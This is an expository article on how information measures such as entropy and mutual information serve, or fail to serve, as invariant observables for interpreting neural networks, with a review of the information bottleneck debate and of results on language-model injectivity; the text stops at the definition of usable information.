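# Information-theoretic invariants as a basis for interpreting neural network computation

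## Information measures and what it means for one to be invariant

Information theory is the mathematical study of uncertainty, and of how learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a paper about sending messages over noisy channels. Statisticians, physicists and biologists have since adopted its measures, as have researchers who want to understand what trained neural networks compute. Part of the appeal is generality, since these measures can detect that two variables carry information about each other even when their correlation is zero.

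An observable is a quantity computed from a network and read as a summary of what the network does. Some information measures look like good observables because they are invariant, meaning that their value stays the same when the description of the system changes. It is an open question whether this makes them a sound basis for interpreting a network, and much of the confusion comes from calling a measure "invariant" without saying which changes it is invariant to.

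### A network as a set of random variables

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Its units, or "neurons", are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a simple function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. The weights change during training but are fixed afterward, and in an ordinary network the same input then always produces the same activations.

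The randomness comes only from the data. When an input is drawn at random from some collection, every activation becomes a random variable, as does the correct label. An information measure therefore describes a network together with a distribution of inputs, and all the values may change if the same network is given a different set of images.

### Entropy, mutual information and the chain rule

The entropy of a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x) is

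H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

Entropy measures average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A variable that takes four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify its value with the best choice of questions.

Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. Entropy should vary continuously with the probabilities; it should grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely; and it should be the same whether a choice is described as one step or two. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can pick among them directly, or first toss a fair coin and then, half the time, choose between the last two at odds of two to one. Both descriptions give 1.46 bits. Only one formula meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit.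 The third requirement is a demand for invariance, though Shannon put little weight on the derivation and wrote that the real justification of his definitions would "reside in their implications".

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Uncertainties add up in sequence, a fact known as the chain rule:

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X).

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

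I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

By the chain rule, this is also the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy, H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). Mutual information is therefore symmetric. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is what Y adds about X for someone who already has Z. Mutual information has its own chain rule, which splits what two sources carry about a target T into the contribution of the first and what the second adds to it:

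I(X₁,X₂;T) = I(X₁;T) + I(X₂;T|X₁).

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let T be their sum. T is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so H(T) = 1.5 bits. Given X₁, T has two equally likely values, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(X₁;T) = 0.5 bits. Learning X₂ as well determines T, so I(X₂;T|X₁) = 1 bit. These two amounts add up to the 1.5 bits of H(T).

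On its own, the second coin also gives only half a bit about the sum, but it gives a full bit to someone who has seen the first. Xie, in lecture slides for a course at Duke University, uses the same coins to show that conditioning can create mutual information. I(X₁;X₂) = 0 because the coins are independent, but I(X₁;X₂|T) is half a bit because the sum is 1 half the time, and then either coin reveals the other.

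### Processing cannot add information

Suppose that C depends on A only through B, written A → B → C. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B).

The proof takes one line of the chain rule. Expand I(A;B,C) in both orders, as I(A;C) + I(A;B|C) and as I(A;B) + I(A;C|B). The last term is zero, because C has nothing to say about A once B is known. What remains is an exact expression for the loss:

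I(A;B) − I(A;C) = I(A;B|C).

Equality holds exactly when I(A;B|C) = 0, that is, when B contains no information about A that C lacks. In the coin example, the sum T carries 0.5 bits about the first coin. If a unit outputs 1 when T equals 2 and 0 otherwise, its output carries 0.31 bits about that coin, and no later processing of the output can recover the difference.

Each layer of a network depends on the input only through the layer before it, so information about the label never increases from one layer to the next. (Where connections skip a layer, "the layer" has to include everything that travels forward alongside it.) The raw pixels therefore hold at least as much information about the label as the final layer does. A classifier changes the form of this information without adding to it, which makes mutual information with the label a poor measure of what the network achieves.

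### What survives a change of labels or units

A re-encoding is an invertible relabelling of the values of one variable. Renaming the outcomes of a die, or swapping 0 and 1 on a coin, does not change the entropy, because the formula contains only the probabilities. Mutual information is also unchanged, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show by applying the data processing inequality twice. Going from X to its re-encoding f(X) cannot increase the information about Y, and neither can going back, so both steps leave it unchanged.

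The result extends to continuous variables. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves that I(X;Y) = I(f(X);g(Y)) for any continuous maps f and g that send distinct points to distinct points. Such maps may bend or stretch a variable, or embed it in a space of more dimensions, as when a line is rolled into a spiral in the plane. An ordinary correlation coefficient is not invariant under these maps.

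Entropy itself does not extend so well. The continuous counterpart, differential entropy, replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density p:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

A probability density depends on the units of its variable, and so does differential entropy. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a differential entropy of zero. Doubling the variable spreads the same probability over twice the length at half the density, which raises the differential entropy to one bit. Halving it instead gives minus one bit. Shannon stated the general rule that a linear change of coordinates adds the logarithm of the absolute value of its determinant. Doubling every activation in a layer of 512 units would therefore add 512 bits to the layer's differential entropy without adding any information about the input. A rotation has determinant 1 and adds nothing. Differential entropy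 is invariant under rotations but not under rescaling, so it would be wrong to call it simply "invariant" or "not invariant".

Rounding the activations into bins of equal width gives ordinary discrete entropies, but this only hides the dependence on units. For fine bins, halving the bin width adds about one bit to the entropy.

Mutual information, h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y), does not change when X is doubled, because h(X) and h(X,Y) each increase by one bit and the increases cancel. This cancellation requires the terms to be finite. According to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a continuous variable has infinite mutual information with an exact copy of itself, whereas for a discrete variable I(X;X) is H(X).

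### Invariant under what?

A claim that a quantity is invariant is incomplete unless it specifies which changes leave the quantity the same. At least five kinds of change matter for neural networks, and a quantity can be invariant under one but not another.

| What changes | Example | Keeps its value | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of a single variable | Double one unit's activation | Mutual information between that unit and the label | Differential entropy |
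| Mixing of several variables | Rotate a layer's coordinates | Information between the whole layer and the label | Information between one unit and the label |
| The network's internals, with every output preserved | Double a unit's activation and halve the weights that read it | Information between the network's output and the label | Differential entropy of the hidden layer |
| Rule for splitting information into parts | Use another definition of "redundant" | Average degree of redundancy | Most individual parts |
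| Estimator | Count neighbours instead of filling bins | The true value | The estimate from a finite sample |

Intuition most often goes wrong in the step from re-encoding variables to mixing them, which can change how much information individual variables carry even when the total stays the same. In the two-coin example, we can replace the pair (X₁, X₂) with (X₁, P), where P is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Since X₁ and P together determine X₂, no information is lost, and the pair still carries 1.5 bits about the sum T. But P alone carries 1 bit about T, whereas X₂ alone carried half a bit.

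Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, put the general rule in one equation. Write I(X,Y,Z) for the total dependence among three variables, the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. If an invertible map turns the pair (X,Y) into (X′,Y′), then

I(X′,Y′,Z) = I(X,Y,Z) + [I(X′,Y′) − I(X,Y)].

Rotating the pair of activations can change the information they share with each other, but not the information the pair shares with Z. The change can be sizeable. For example, two independent normally distributed activations with standard deviations 1 and 2 share no information, but after a 45-degree rotation they have a correlation of 0.6 and share 0.32 bits.

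Changes that preserve the network's function overlap with re-encodings and mixings but match neither group exactly. Doubling a ReLU unit's output and halving its outgoing weights is a re-encoding that preserves the function. Rotating hidden coordinates is a mixing, and it preserves the function only where the surrounding weights can undo the rotation. Other function-preserving changes are not relabellings. If every weight leaving a unit is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the network's output, and some of those values would make the unit an excellent predictor of the label. The information between the whole layer and the label can therefore increase while the network's behaviour stays the same. So even a quantity that is invariant to every invertible mixing of a layer may not be invariant to every change that preserves the function.

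The fourth kind of change is a change in the rule used for partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Researchers have proposed many rules, which give different splits. *Shannon observables* (2025) identifies two averages, the average degree of redundancy and the average degree of vulnerability, that depend only on Shannon entropies and are therefore the same under any of the PID rules it considers. The amount of information at any one degree generally depends on the rule. Invariance to the choice of rule does not make the averages invariant to mixing, because the average degree of redundancy counts how many single sources reveal a bit, and mixing replaces those sources with others.

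### The estimator is a separate problem

The first four rows of the table concern the quantity itself, so a proof can settle whether the invariance holds. The fifth is a requirement on how the quantity is measured. Nobody knows the true distribution of a network's activations, so any reported mutual information for continuous activations is an estimate from a finite sample, and proving that the true value is invariant does not prove that the estimate is.

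The widely used method of Kraskov and colleagues shows why. For every data point, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of X and Y. It then counts the points within that distance along X alone and along Y alone. Low counts indicate strong dependence. The method avoids estimating the entropies separately because their errors would probably not cancel in the way the exact terms do. But it relies on distances, which a re-encoding changes. For example, stretching one region of the space gives some points new neighbours.

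Czyż and colleagues built forty problems for testing estimators of mutual information. They started from distributions where its value was known and applied transformations that provably preserve it, so they could check each estimate against the right answer. Their hardest transformation was a spiral, which rotates each point about the origin by an angle that grows with the square of its distance. The estimates generally got worse as the spiral tightened. In one series, with 10,000 samples and three dimensions on each side, estimators based on neural networks were accurate up to about 5 nats (7.2 bits) on normal distributions. After the spiral, which left the true values unchanged, they were already inaccurate at 2 nats (2.9 bits).

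Estimates also get worse as the number of dimensions grows. When only two pairs of coordinates carried the dependence, the nearest-neighbour method recovered about 70% of the true information with five dimensions on each side and about 10% with twenty-five. Twenty-five dimensions is small for a hidden layer. These are synthetic problems, and real activations may be easier to estimate from in some respects, but they usually have no known true value to check against. At best, an estimate can be checked against a bound. With 4,000 possible labels, for example, no layer can hold more than about 12 bits about the label, so an estimate above that is wrong.

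### Quantities that stay constant during training

Conservation laws in neural network training are easy to confuse with these invariants. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously down the gradient of the error, certain functions of the weights never change. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) gives the smallest case, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v. Gradient flow changes u at a rate proportional to v, and v at the same multiple of u, so u² − v² stays constant. In deeper linear networks the same holds for UᵢᵀUᵢ − Uᵢ₊₁Uᵢ₊₁ᵀ, which compares adjacent weight matrices, and in ReLU networks it holds for the diagonal entries of that matrix. *Transformative or Conservative* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) reports similar laws for attention layers and shows that training in small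 random steps preserves them only approximately. These quantities can be computed from the weights alone, without data or a probability distribution, so they are not information measures. They can also differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, u = v = 1 and u = 2, v = 1/2 give the same function, but u² − v² is 0 in the first case and 3.75 in the second. Mutual information between a layer and the label, by contrast, is unchanged by re-encoding but can change at every step of training.

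### Why invariance is worth having, and why it is not enough

Two people who study the same network in different coordinates should agree about what it computes. Doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so a measure that changes under this rescaling depends at least partly on how the network is written down.

The argument works only for changes that are redescriptions, and deciding which changes qualify takes judgement. A compensated rotation of a hidden layer can be treated as a change of notation if the aim is to learn what the network computes from input to output. But the rotation replaces the individual units, so if the aim is to learn what those units do, a measure can correctly change in response.

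Invariance alone does not show that a quantity is useful. A constant such as 7 is invariant under any change of coordinates, decomposition rule or estimator, but it is useless as an observable. More generally, a quantity that is invariant under a transformation cannot distinguish an object from its transformed version. Discrete entropy is invariant under all re-encodings, so it depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which values were close together or what order they came in. Similarly, a label scrambled by an invertible cipher has exactly as much mutual information with the original as a plain copy does, even if no practical reader could decipher it. The mutual information between a deterministic network's input and one of its hidden layers is often infinite or constant regardless of what the network has learned, even though it seems like a natural observable.

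## Mutual information between a network's input and its layers

In many deterministic networks, the mutual information between the input X and a hidden layer T cannot fall as the network learns. One might expect it to fall in a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, because the later layers should presumably keep the identity of the digit and drop irrelevant details such as the slant of the pen.

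### Why the value is constant or infinite

The argument has two premises. One is that the network adds no noise. The same input then always produces the same activations, so H(T|X) = 0 and

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

The other is that the layer is injective, or one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations. T is then a re-encoding of X, so H(T) = H(X). For discrete inputs it follows that

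I(X;T) = H(X).

The right-hand side depends only on the data. For 60,000 distinct, equally likely images it is log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits, whether the weights are trained or random.

Injectivity is easy to achieve on a finite dataset. For example, tanh, an S-shaped activation function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, is strictly increasing, so a tanh unit gives two images the same activation only if their weighted sums are exactly equal. With randomly drawn weights, this has probability zero. Even a layer with a single tanh unit can therefore carry all 15.9 bits, most of them far down in the decimal places of its activation. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) likewise argue in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that later layers of a deep network can have fewer units and still lose essentially no information, because arbitrarily fine variations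 in the activations can encode the input.

For continuous inputs, I(X;T) is usually infinite. Rounding T into bins cannot increase its mutual information with X, so I(X;T) is at least as large as the entropy of the binned activations. If the activations vary continuously, that entropy grows without limit as the bins get narrower. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that I(X;T) is infinite for many common activation functions, including tanh.

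A layer's mutual information with the label Y does not help much. It is finite when there are finitely many labels, but for an injective layer it equals I(X;Y), which also depends only on the data.

### Where the premises fail

ReLU units can discard information because they turn every negative number into zero. If the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 are equally likely, a ReLU unit with weight 1 outputs 0, 0, 1 and 3. The input has 2 bits of entropy and the output has 1.5. But a layer gives the same output for two inputs only if every one of its units does, and this becomes rare as layers get wider. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of some twenty studies, describes a ReLU network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Three of its layers had only 20 units each. Even when activations were rounded into bins of width 0.5, the estimated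 mutual information between the input and each layer approached the maximum possible for the dataset.

Computers also have finite precision. In exact arithmetic tanh(10) and tanh(11) differ, but in the common 32-bit format both round to 1, so a unit with large weights can map different inputs to the same output. However, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, treated 32-bit activations as discrete values and found almost no loss of information between layers.

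Some networks contain noise. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training. Noise can make I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights, but most networks run without it once training ends.

### Language models keep the whole prompt

Modern language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector of activations, called a hidden state, at each token's position. In the usual "decoder-only" design, each hidden state depends on the current token and those before it. Many components are not injective on their own. Normalisation, for instance, discards a vector's scale, so it was natural to assume that the whole model loses information about its prompt.

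In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that any two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random initial weights. The proof assumes that the vocabulary and prompt length are finite and that the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution. It also assumes that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, on all the data or on batches, with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that tanh satisfies and ReLU does not.

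In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' last hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random initial weights avoid with probability one. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different last hidden states. They then show that a step of gradient descent can change the distribution of the weights but cannot concentrate it on a set of measure zero. Since there are finitely many prompts, the result extends from one pair to all pairs.

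One exception is when two tokens have exactly the same embedding, the vector that represents a token on entry to the model, because swapping them changes nothing. The theorem also concerns exact arithmetic, and rounding can create collisions, so its relevance to real models is partly an empirical question. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, code and other text, and compared the last hidden states of about 5 billion pairs in each of several models. They found no collisions, counting any distance below 0.000001 as one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. In a more targeted search, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every possible token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs, again without finding a collision. Storing the weights at 4-bit or 8-bit precision also produced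 no collisions.

Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers prompts from hidden states, working from left to right. Given the tokens recovered so far, it tries candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the observed hidden state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SipIt needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state.

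Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the hidden state, then looks for a matching token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. In a direct comparison, SipIt recovered all of the prompts and was at least 27 times faster. The hidden states held the same information in every case, so the differences in success came from the search.

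Therefore, I(prompt; last hidden state) = H(prompt) for any distribution of prompts, both before and after training. Researchers train small models called probes to read some property off a hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still in the state. Every property of the prompt is also present in the state of a randomly initialised model, so a successful probe shows only that the property is accessible to that probe, which is a claim about usable information.

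### The information plane

The interest in I(X;T) comes largely from the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced around 2000. The aim is a summary T of the input X that keeps what is relevant to a target Y and little else. Formally, one chooses T to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where a larger β puts more weight on keeping relevant information. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed viewing the layers of a deep network as successive summaries of this kind. Each layer then becomes a point in the "information plane", with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical.

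Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, plotted these points during training. Their network had tanh units in hidden layers that narrowed from ten units to three, and it learned to assign one of two labels to each of 4,096 binary patterns. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins. The layers' information about the label rose during a short "fitting" phase, and their information about the input then fell during a much longer "compression" phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby linked compression to generalisation, the network's accuracy on new examples, and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small sample of the data.

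The theory was attractive because two numbers per layer might explain why deep learning works. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested its main claims and found that none held in general. Compression appeared with tanh units, whose activations cluster near −1 and 1 as the weights grow, but generally not with linear or ReLU units. It also appeared when each update used the full dataset, so it did not require the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Compression did not track generalisation either. In Geiger's account of the experiments, a badly overfitted tanh network compressed, while a linear network that generalised well did not. The journal version (2019) traces the original claims to the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information in a deterministic network.

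During the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the group did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still saw no compression in their ReLU networks. Studies by other groups did not settle the question. Of the twenty entries in Geiger's table of studies, six reported compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results.

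Both sides were arguing about a quantity that could not have changed, at least in the tanh network. There are 4,096 equally likely input patterns, so the true I(X;T) is 12 bits in every layer for almost any choice of weights. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened towards 12 bits. The drop described as "compression" is a drop in the entropy of the binned activations. This entropy is high when the activations are spread over many bins and low when they are concentrated in a few, so it measures how tightly the layer clusters its inputs.

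Binned estimates can violate the data processing inequality, under which no layer can have more information about the input than the layer before it. Geiger cites a network in which the estimate was higher for the fourth hidden layer than for the third, because the fourth had more units and therefore more bins. He concludes that information planes made with different estimators are not comparable, even when their axes have the same labels.

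### A rise and fall with no change in information

One unit is enough to produce both phases. Suppose the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 are equally likely and the unit outputs tanh(wx). If training rewards the unit for matching the sign of x, the weight w will grow. We then divide the output range from −1 to 1 into four equal bins.

At w = 0.1 the activations are about −0.29, −0.10, 0.10 and 0.29. Two fall in each of the two middle bins, so the binned estimate is 1 bit. At w = 0.3 they are about −0.72, −0.29, 0.29 and 0.72, one in each of the four bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. At w = 2 they are about ±0.96 and just inside ±1. Two fall in each of the two outer bins, so the estimate is 1 bit again.

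| w | Activations for x = 1 and x = 3 | 4 bins | 8 bins | 100 bins | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 and 0.291 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.291 and 0.716 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 0.964 and 1.000 (rounded) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The true mutual information is 2 bits at every step, because the four activations are always different. With four bins, the estimate rises and then falls, so the unit seems to gain information about its input and then lose the irrelevant part. At w = 2, the bin still shows the sign of x but not its size. With eight bins, the estimates in the table no longer rise, and with 100 bins they neither rise nor fall.

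Replacing tanh with a linear unit, which outputs wx, reproduces the main finding of Saxe and colleagues. With bins of the same width (0.5) continuing in both directions, the estimates are 1, 2 and 2 bits. There is no compression because the activations keep spreading as w grows.

### Adding noise to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made the true value of I(X;T) informative by changing the network. They added independent, normally distributed noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement. Two activations that differ by much less than the noise then give the next layer practically indistinguishable inputs. I(X;T) becomes finite and is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters of activations.

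A little noise did not harm performance. On MNIST, their ordinary network made about 50 errors on the validation images, compared with 51 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2, and about 2,200 at 0.5. Measuring mutual information was harder, because the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of units. For one plot, their theorem required 4 billion samples to keep the error within about 10% of the vertical scale. They used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the result.

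In a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's tanh network, mutual information fell during training when the representations of inputs of the same class moved closer together. This compression almost disappeared when Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped most units from saturating. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. Late in training, test loss began to rise only in the network that compressed. This is only one comparison, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression causes good generalisation.

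The noise level affects the result much as the bin width does. With little noise, inputs of the same class start out distinguishable and then merge, so the information falls. With a lot of noise, they are indistinguishable from the start, and the information mostly rises as the classes separate. The measurement describes a real property of the noisy network, but each noise level defines a different network.

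Noise also removes one of the invariances that made mutual information attractive. Doubling a ReLU unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights can raise I(X;T), because the signal becomes twice as large relative to noise of a fixed size. This is reasonable if the network itself contains the noise, since the next layer receives a cleaner signal. If the noise is added only to analyze a deterministic network, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

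### Exact values in quantised networks

Quantisation avoids noise by restricting activations to a limited number of levels while the network runs. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks with 8-bit activations, so each unit could take at most 256 values. The next layer receives only the rounded values, which means the network also loses any information that rounding destroys. This differs from binning, where the network still uses the distinctions that the analyst discards.

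They ran Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task 50 times each with tanh and ReLU networks. They computed the values over all 4,096 possible inputs, so there was no sampling error. The output layer showed fitting followed by compression in both networks, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. Each side of the dispute was therefore partly right, since compression can occur without being an artefact of binning but is not a general feature of training.

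The exact mutual information tends to be informative only when the network is small or coarse enough to lose information. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues got informative values from a network that passed each image through a layer of two units, which limited its accuracy to around 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, but their mutual information stayed at the maximum in nearly every layer, even with 8-bit activations. In the original task, coarser 4-bit activations made more layers distinguishable but worsened the fit.

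### The study of 375 binary networks

In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (May 2026), Nothnagel and Geiger analyse networks in which each unit in the hidden fully connected layers outputs either 0 or 1, the coarsest possible quantisation. A layer of D binary units has at most 2ᴰ states, so its entropy H(T) is at most D bits, and I(X;T), which equals H(T), is always finite.

Mutual information can be hard to estimate even when it is finite. The simplest method counts how often each state occurs in the samples and puts the frequencies into the entropy formula. If there are far more possible states than samples, nearly every sample has a different state, and the estimate approaches log₂ N for N samples regardless of the true entropy. In a simulation with 1,000 samples and independent binary units, the estimates began to fall below the true entropy at about seven or eight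 units. Nothnagel and Geiger concluded from theory and simulation that about 800 samples are enough for seven binary units and 10,000 for ten.

Nothnagel and Geiger point out that the study by Lorenzen and colleagues falls outside these limits. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations has 2⁶⁴ possible states, so reliable estimation could require around 10³⁵ samples. Their objection is fair for the MNIST results if those are meant to describe digits in general, but it does not affect the results on the 4,096 patterns, because that dataset is the whole population.

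For the new study, Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments three times each. They used the 4,096-pattern task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with several architectures and ten strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They measured compression as the percentage by which I(X;T) fell from its peak during training to its average over the last 50 epochs (passes through the training data). In most experiments, the drop was at least 25%. In one MNIST network, I(X;T) for the last hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had reduced the images to roughly one pattern per digit.

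This measure favors the theory because it counts any drop from the peak, including one early in training. In the plotted examples, the peak came in the first epoch, probably because random initial weights produce random binary patterns. A drop that starts this early is not the late second phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described.

The link between compression and generalisation was weak and inconsistent. For each architecture and layer, Nothnagel and Geiger computed the rank correlation between the final I(X;T) and accuracy on held-out data. If compression helps, the correlation should be negative. It was significantly negative in 4 of 19 cases and significantly positive in 12, with values from −0.76 to 0.86. (Two of the positive cases came from layers slightly too wide for reliable estimates.) Part of the explanation is that I(X;T) can fall either because a layer drops irrelevant detail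 or because it drops information needed for the task, as happens when weight decay is too strong.

These networks are tiny, and the reliable estimates cover only their narrowest layers. But they are among the few cases where I(X;T) is finite, varies with the weights and can be estimated well. Even in these cases, I(X;T) predicts generalisation poorly.

### Language-model training as lossy compression

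In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) applied the two-phase theory to large language models. They studied checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo2, a family of openly released models, and reported that the 7-billion-parameter model first expands its representations and then slowly compresses them. They describe the result as a nearly optimal compression of the training data for predicting what comes next. This appears to conflict with the proof that language models lose no information about their prompts.

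The conflict disappears given what Conklin and colleagues measured. Their estimator, which they call soft entropy, scales every hidden state to length one, so that only its direction matters. It then divides each state into shares among 100 random reference directions, with larger shares for closer directions. It averages these shares over many hidden states to get a distribution over the 100 directions, and computes the entropy of that distribution. This is a soft form of binning. They average the result over all layers and normalise it to lie between 0 and 1.

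The mutual information estimate is the entropy of all the hidden states minus the average entropy among those that share a label. For information about the input, the label is the current token or a sequence of two to four tokens ending with it. For information about the output, the label is the tokens that follow. The full prompt is never used as a label because most long prompts occur only once in the data. The estimated information about the input is therefore high when each token's hidden states point in distinctive directions, and it falls when different tokens come to share directions.

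The objection to I(X;T) applies here with a small change, because the current token does not determine the hidden state, which also depends on earlier tokens. But if the hidden state determines the whole prompt, it also determines the current token. The true mutual information between them is then H(token), which is the same at every checkpoint. The hidden state's true mutual information with the following tokens is also fixed, because it equals the information the prompt carries about them. So the rise and fall that Conklin and colleagues plot cannot be a change in true mutual information, to the extent that the injectivity theorem describes these models. They do not claim that it is, and write that they are not estimating the entropy of the true distribution and that the estimates are for comparing models on the same data. The change is in how strongly the direction of a hidden state depends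 on the current token. "Forgetting" is a misleading word for this, since the text remains recoverable.

This geometric change may still be important. The two phases also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other datasets. However, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model expanded but did not compress much. Across 47 open models, Conklin and colleagues divided the estimated output information by the estimated input information and compared this ratio with average performance on six benchmarks. The correlation was 0.52, but only 0.07 for instruction following alone. These correlations do not show that compression causes good performance. Also, "optimal" refers to a simplified bound, because the exact one required too much computation for large vocabularies.

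Doubling a hidden state does not change the estimate, because the estimator's first step removes the state's length. Rotating all the states does not change the estimate on average, because the reference directions are random. Stretching a single coordinate does change it, although the true mutual information would stay the same.

### Clustering may be worth measuring anyway

Goldfeld and colleagues still saw value in the earlier experiments. They argued that clustering was the interesting phenomenon all along, and that binned entropy can track it with little computation. Geiger takes a similar view of the information plane, which summarises the geometry of a whole layer in two numbers per epoch and can reveal effects of regularisation that accuracy alone would miss.

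A classifier eventually has to separate the classes, and a layer that gathers each class into its own cluster makes that easier for later layers. True mutual information does not measure this progress, because it does not change under any invertible re-encoding.

But clustering needs its own justification as an observable. It depends on scale, so results need to state the bin width or noise level and how it compares with the range of the activations. Binned entropy also fails to detect clustering in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and sorted each activation into just two bins, yet the entropy of every layer stayed close to its maximum throughout training. They could still detect the clustering from pairwise distances, because in the later layers the activations for images of the same digit moved closer together than those for different digits.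 Tight clusters are also not necessary for good performance, since their network without them was 98% accurate.

Experiments also need controls for changes unrelated to the task. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tracked two other information measures while a small trained layer learned to predict the output of chaotic systems from a fixed random network. Both measures changed early in training and again later. When Rajpal and Goodman scrambled the targets in time, or took them from a different sequence, only the early change appeared. Without this control, the early change could have been mistaken for learning the task.

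## Information that a limited reader can extract

Mutual information does not capture a classifier's progress in separating its classes, because it assumes a reader with unlimited ability to extract information. Usable information assumes a more limited reader. This measure is deliberately less invariant, so that it can reflect changes that make information easier to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a class V of predictors. Each predictor f takes a value x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible label y. Its log loss on an example is log₂ (1/f[x](y)), so confident mistakes are expensive. The lowest average loss that predictors in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, is the V-entropy:

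H_V(Y|X) = inf E[log₂ (1/f[X](Y))], over all f in V.

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. Usable information, also called V-information, is the difference that the input makes:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

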